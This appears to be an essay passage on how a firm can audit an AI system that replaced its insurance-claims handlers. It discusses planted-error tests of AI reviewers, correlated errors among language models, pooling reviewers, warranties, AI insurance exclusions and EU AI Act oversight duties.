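Tests with planted errors show how well AI reviewers do. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best of 11 AI systems caught 71 of them, at about four cents each, and the worst caught 30. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in papers from two fields. The best systems caught 71 percent in astrophysics and 81 percent in machine learning, and most had false-positive rates below 10 percent. The managers whom Wiles and colleagues studied caught about 41 percent, but they were in a hurry and the tasks were different.

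Every system in Litvak's test missed the same seven errors, all of which were deletions of something the paper needed. An AI reviewer might similarly miss that a claim file has no photograph of the roof. Chohlas-Wood's simulation also assumes that AI can't flag income from a job that an applicant for food benefits never mentioned. Even so, reviewing cases with both AI flags and risk scores in the simulation cost about a seventh as much as using risk scores alone. But the simulation assumes that the AI flags 80 percent of the errors visible in a file, and nobody has yet shown that it can.

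Catalini and colleagues assumed that AI systems share blind spots, and several studies have measured how often they do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covered more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guesses. More accurate models shared more of their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time.

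Choosing a reviewer from a different developer helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, break the problem down with a standard formula. If two models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of all false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 10 percent of false claims and their errors are unrelated, both will accept 1 percent of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, which Gorbett and colleagues measured within model families by one method, the share rises to 4.2 percent. With their figure for different families, 0.26, it is 3.3 percent. A reviewer from the same family that accepted only 5 percent of false claims would do better than either, at 2.9 percent. So the insurer should care more about how accurate its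 reviewer is than about who made it.

Adding reviewers and taking a vote doesn't help much either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models from seven families provided about as much information as two independent judges. On the Colombian questions, a vote among 15 models was right 84 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. Yet on 98 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 had the right answer.

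This suggests sending a claim to a person if any one of several reviewers objects. When Litvak pooled the errors found by all the systems, the total rose from 71 to 93. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) also found that a review by the model that had written the work plus one by another model caught 57 percent of planted errors, while two reviews by the first model caught 43 percent. But two reviews by the other model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the other model may just have been the better reviewer.

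Pooling also combines the reviewers' false alarms. If three reviewers each wrongly flagged a different 5 percent of the insurer's 50,000 claims, people would have to check 7,500 false flags. At the five minutes per flag that Chohlas-Wood assumes, this would take about a third of one person's working year.

Shared mistakes do the most harm when a firm uses an AI reviewer to compare its AI with the people it replaced. Suppose the reviewer catches 80 percent of the old handlers' serious errors but only 53 percent of the AI's, because it shares some of the AI's weaknesses. It would find 61 of the handlers' 76 errors and 60 of the AI's 114. The $95,000 audit would show no change, although serious errors had risen by half. To guard against this, the firm would also need experts to read a random sample of the files the AI reviewer passed.

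### Making somebody else pay for errors

A warranty gives the vendor a reason to find errors itself. Offering one is also some evidence that the system is accurate, because an accurate system costs less to cover. But if the AI makes 1,500 serious errors a year at $12,000 each, a full warranty would cost the vendor $18 million, and its fee is only $1 million. The vendor might agree to pay something for errors above the old rate of 2 percent, but it and the buyer would then need an audit to establish the AI's error rate.

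The firm could also buy insurance against its AI's mistakes, and the insurer would want to inspect the system first. But Lucas's *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (2026) reports that exclusions for AI are spreading through general and professional liability policies. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risks to insurers, says in Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (2026) that most companies haven't bought AI-specific policies. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes a start-up, Harbor, that plans to monitor a company's AI agents, block bad decisions and cover the remaining risk with its own money.

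Insurers have little experience to base prices on. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits, few of which involved companies that merely use AI. These companies' AI may rarely cause losses, or the companies and their customers may not have noticed the losses yet.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act will require a firm that uses a high-risk AI system to follow the developer's instructions, monitor how the system operates and report serious incidents. The firm will also have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the system's logs for at least six months.

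These duties have not started yet. According to National Law Review, an amendment published in July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment and credit assessment, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) lists 2 August 2028 as the start date for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing life and health insurance but not deciding home insurance claims, so these duties would not apply to the insurer. They would apply to a bank that used AI to assess borrowers, but the bank could comply without comparing the AI's error rate with that of its former staff. If a court ruled on a decision 18 months after it was made, a firm that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted the relevant ones a year earlier.

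### Experts who have already left

The biggest obstacle is that most of these methods need people who can tell a right decision from a wrong one, and the insurer has dismissed 55 of its 60 handlers. Some might return as contractors, but fewer will be available each year. The firm can set up a new comparison group only if it still has people who know the old way of working.

All this would have been easier before the dismissals. In a three-month trial with random assignment, the AI and the handlers would each have decided about 6,250 claims, well over the 3,800 needed for the audit. Keeping the 55 handlers for those months would have cost $1.1 million in wages. But the AI would have freed half of the sixty handlers' time, about 14,000 hours, so they could have done nearly all of the 15,200-hour full audit themselves. Because their jobs would have depended on the result, the firm would have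 had to hide from them which decisions were the AI's.
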